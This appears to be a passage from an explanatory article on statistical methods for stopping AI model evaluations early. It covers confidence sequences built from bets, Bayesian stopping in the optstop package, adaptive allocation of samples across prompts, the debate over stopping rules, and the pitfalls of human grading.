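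Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct intervals from bets. They keep a separate stake against every possible value of a model's average score. At any moment, the interval contains the values against which the stake hasn't yet reached 20. These intervals form a confidence sequence, meaning there is at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true value only if the sample size is fixed beforehand.

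Intervals that remain valid whenever you stop are wider than ordinary ones. With 30 successes in 100 images, an ordinary interval for p runs from 21% to 40%. A simple confidence sequence, which weights all alternative values of p equally, gives 17% to 46%.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A Bayesian evaluator updates the prior after each batch of grades and stops when the credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability, is narrow enough.

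Pilditch, at the UK AI Security Institute, built this rule into a software package called optstop. By default it uses 97% intervals, and in its main test it stopped when the interval was less than 5 points wide. If p were the same for every prompt, reaching that width would take about 1,900 samples at p = 50% but about 360 at p = 5%, because results vary less near the extremes. In practice p differs between prompts, so optstop uses a hierarchical model, which estimates each prompt's success rate partly from the results on the others. Optstop can also stop repeating one prompt while continuing with the rest. If the interval never becomes narrow enough, optstop stops once further samples barely narrow it.

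Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with ten attempts at each of 200 items. All the trials ran while the software recorded where it would have stopped, so the short and full evaluations used the same outputs. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have changed the scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

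Stopping early saved 59% to 84% of the trials with yes/no scores and 93% to 97% with continuous scores, because each continuous score carries more information. Pilditch therefore suggests finer scales where the task allows them. But the tests with continuous scores stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before the model had tried every item, so someone who needs to know about particular items would have to continue.

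A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In a simulation where success rates varied moderately between items, optstop's 94% intervals for yes/no scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore notes that the promised width does not guarantee accuracy.

#### When successes are rare

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is risky when successes are rare, because a run of failures narrows it quickly. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then sees only failures. After 68 failures, the 97% interval runs from 0% to just under 5%, so a rule that requires a width below 5 percentage points ends the sampling. A model with a 1% success rate has about an even chance of failing 68 times in a row, in which case the evaluator would miss its rare successes.

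optstop takes extra care when measured success falls below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the real interval has to be less than 1 point wide. In the simplified example, stopping would then take 348 failures in a row, and a model with p = 1% would fail that many times only 3% of the time.

The nine settings didn't test this precaution, since their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the precaution, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. Multiplying the width by ten or more used most of the 2,000 trials and improved the estimate only slightly.

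That experiment applied the extra care to estimates below 10%, but optstop's default limit is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above the default limit, so optstop might still stop too soon on the kind of model the precaution is meant for. An evaluator looking for rare, dangerous successes should raise the limit or require a minimum number of samples.

### Moving samples to uncertain prompts

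An evaluator can also use early results to decide which prompt to sample next. Suppose the aim is to count the prompts on which an image model succeeds more than half the time. After ten images each, it has nine successes on one prompt and five on another. The first prompt almost certainly belongs in the count, and another image is unlikely to change that. It is still unclear whether the second belongs, so the next image is more useful there.

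*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* turns this reasoning into a rule for choosing which prompt to sample next. For each prompt, the method calculates g, the probability that p is below the threshold. The uncertainty about whether the prompt belongs in the count is g(1 − g), which is largest when g = 0.5. The method then samples the prompt for which one more sample would reduce this uncertainty the most on average.

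If all values of p were equally likely at first, g is 0.6% for the prompt with nine successes and 50% for the one with five. One more image would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.00004 for the first prompt and 0.013 for the second, which is over 300 times as much.

Experiments on four benchmarks compared this method with cycling through all prompts equally. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the adaptive method reached the same accuracy with 8 samples per question as equal sampling did with 14. It saved a similar share of the samples on household tasks in a simulated environment, and more than half on MT-Bench. These tests were small, with 27 questions, 15 tasks and 80 prompts.

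The method saved nothing when used to count how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of them almost always, and confirming such a high rate takes many samples per request, so moving samples between requests could help little. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method settled the easy cases with few samples and saved 54% to 84% of the samples.

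When samples are allocated adaptively, pooling them all gives too much weight to the uncertain prompts, so the evaluator has to estimate the success rate on each prompt separately before averaging. When comparing two models, the evaluator should also give both the same number of samples on any given prompt. In a simulation with a very small budget, an adaptive rule that did this picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% when every prompt got the same number of samples.

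Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar used the records of earlier models to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one, but choosing at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules. Poor predictions slow the test down, and so does a rule that almost never picks certain questions. When such a question comes up, its result gets extra weight to make up for the times the rule passed it over, so the evaluator must keep bets small to avoid risking the whole stake.

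An evaluator who wants separate results for each type of prompt also has to accept less precision. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single interval for the overall average with one built from separate intervals for each type. With J equally common types and similar variation in each, the second interval is at least √J times as wide. With four types, it is at least twice as wide, and the test needs at least about four times as many samples to make it as narrow as the first.

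### Does the stopping rule matter?

Pocock's test and the betting tests control how often an evaluator would reach a wrong conclusion if the evaluation were repeated many times. Bayesian stopping assumes that the reason for stopping doesn't matter once the grades are in. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1940s.

Suppose a model draws the cubes correctly in 3 of 12 images, and the last image is a success. The evaluator wants to know whether this is good evidence that p is below 50%. If the plan was to draw 12 images, the p-value is the chance of at most three successes in 12 when p = 50%, which is 7.3%. If the plan was to continue until the third success, the p-value is the chance of needing at least 12 images, which is 3.3%. At the usual 5% limit, the same images are significant only under the second plan.

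A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans because the chance of getting these grades in this order doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped. If all values of p were equally likely at first, the probability that p is above 50% is now 4.6%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the principle that the stopping rule shouldn't affect the conclusion to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage heard it from Barnard in 1952 and thought it "patently wrong", but later found it just as obviously right, according to his recollection quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018).

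Supporters value the freedom this gives them to stop at will. In a passage quoted in *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage argue that this freedom restores a simplicity that experiments lost through the emphasis on significance levels. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls stopping at will "cheating" when the researcher reports p-values, but treats it as harmless with a Bayes factor, a number that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data.

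Critics reply that a Bayesian can still often mislead people. Suppose two models are equally good, and the evaluator stops as soon as a 95% credible interval for the win rate excludes 50%. If the prior treats all win rates as equally likely, a credible interval in a large test is almost the same as an ordinary confidence interval, so with 20 checks the evaluator would name a false winner about a quarter of the time, as in the first table.

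The Bayesian can answer that this prior gives no probability to an exact tie. If win rates varied as the prior assumes, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, whatever the stopping rule. Both calculations are correct, but the critic calculates how often the method fails when the models are equal, while the Bayesian averages over all the win rates that seemed possible beforehand. The critic's calculation matters to an evaluator who compares many nearly identical versions of a model, because near-ties will be common.

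*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) points out that some Bayesian methods also control false positives under any stopping rule if the null hypothesis is a single exact value, such as a win rate of 50%. A Bayes factor against such a value behaves like the stake in a betting test, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the null hypothesis is true.

The stopping rule can matter even for a Bayesian. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes informative stopping rules, which carry evidence beyond the observed data. For example, an evaluator might stop because a colleague has seen other images and says the rest are no better. Standard priors can also depend on the stopping rule. For 3 successes in 12 images, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected p of 27% if the evaluator fixed the number of images in advance, and 24% if the evaluator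 planned to stop at the third success.

*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) adds a practical reason. A decision-maker's policy can influence which stopping rules other people choose. For example, if a customer ignores how a seller decided to stop testing, the seller can pick a rule that tends to end on a flattering result. An evaluator who has to convince people with different interests is therefore safer using a method that controls error rates, even if they also report a Bayesian analysis.

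Pilditch invokes Barnard's principle for optstop, but acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly apply to the estimates for single items, because their prior changes with the data.

### When people do the grading

The savings at IBM and in optstop were for automatic scores, which a computer can return one at a time, grading the thousandth answer by the same standard as the first. The IBM team suggests using its method for human annotation but didn't test it. Saving 80% of human ratings would be worth far more than saving 80% of the calls to a small language model, but human grades violate several assumptions behind these methods.

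Human grades usually arrive in batches, which suits Pocock's test. An evaluator who assigns judgments in batches of 177 can easily check the results after each batch. The evaluator should wait for the whole batch, because raters probably finish the easy images first, and an earlier check would overrepresent those images. Waiting lengthens the evaluation, which Ling and colleagues list among the drawbacks of testing in stages. With five checks, raters may have to stop and wait four times.

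Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, and this can make a betting test unreliable. In an extreme case, each rater judges 15 pairs and prefers the same model every time because of its style. An evaluator who bets 20% on every judgment multiplies the stake by 15 after one favourable rater and by more than 200 after two. If raters are equally likely to favour either model, the risk of a false winner is at least 25% instead of 5%, because that is the chance that the first two raters both favour the new model.

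*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) explains that shuffling doesn't solve the same problem for groups of related test items. The evaluator has to bet on each group as a whole. For human grading, that means one bet per rater, based on the share of pairs in which the rater prefers the new model. A fair bet can at most double the stake, so reaching 20 times the starting stake takes at least five raters, however many pairs each of them judges.

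Raters may also become stricter or more lenient as they work. Suppose they pass 35% of a model's images on the first day and 25% on the third, although the images are equally good. An evaluator who stops after the first day reports the higher figure with a narrow interval. Pilditch warns that changes in the model during a test can invalidate a stopping decision, and changes in the raters can do the same. When comparing two models, the evaluator can remove most of this effect by mixing their images throughout the test. When measuring a single model's success rate, the evaluator can slip in images with known grades at regular intervals and check whether the raters' verdicts on them change.

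The order of the prompts matters for every method that stops early. Suppose a list of 1,000 prompts starts with 500 easy ones, on which the model succeeds 95% of the time, and ends with 500 hard ones, on which it succeeds 5% of the time. With one image per prompt, a rule that stops once the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide would end the test after about 360 images and give a success rate of 95%, although the true average is 50%. Pilditch's method requires a random order, but the evaluation software it works with shuffles items only if the user turns that option on.

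Automatic scores can still reduce the number of human grades. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a betting test that starts with a prediction for every prompt and then buys labels one at a time. If the evaluator picks prompts at random, each label gives the estimate

average prediction + (label − prediction for that prompt).

The second part uses human grades as the labels to correct the automatic grader's mistakes on average, and the estimates vary less when the predictions are better. The evaluator can also favour prompts where mistakes seem likely, if the formula divides each correction by how much more often the design picks that prompt. The design may change as grades arrive, but each choice can depend only on grades already received.
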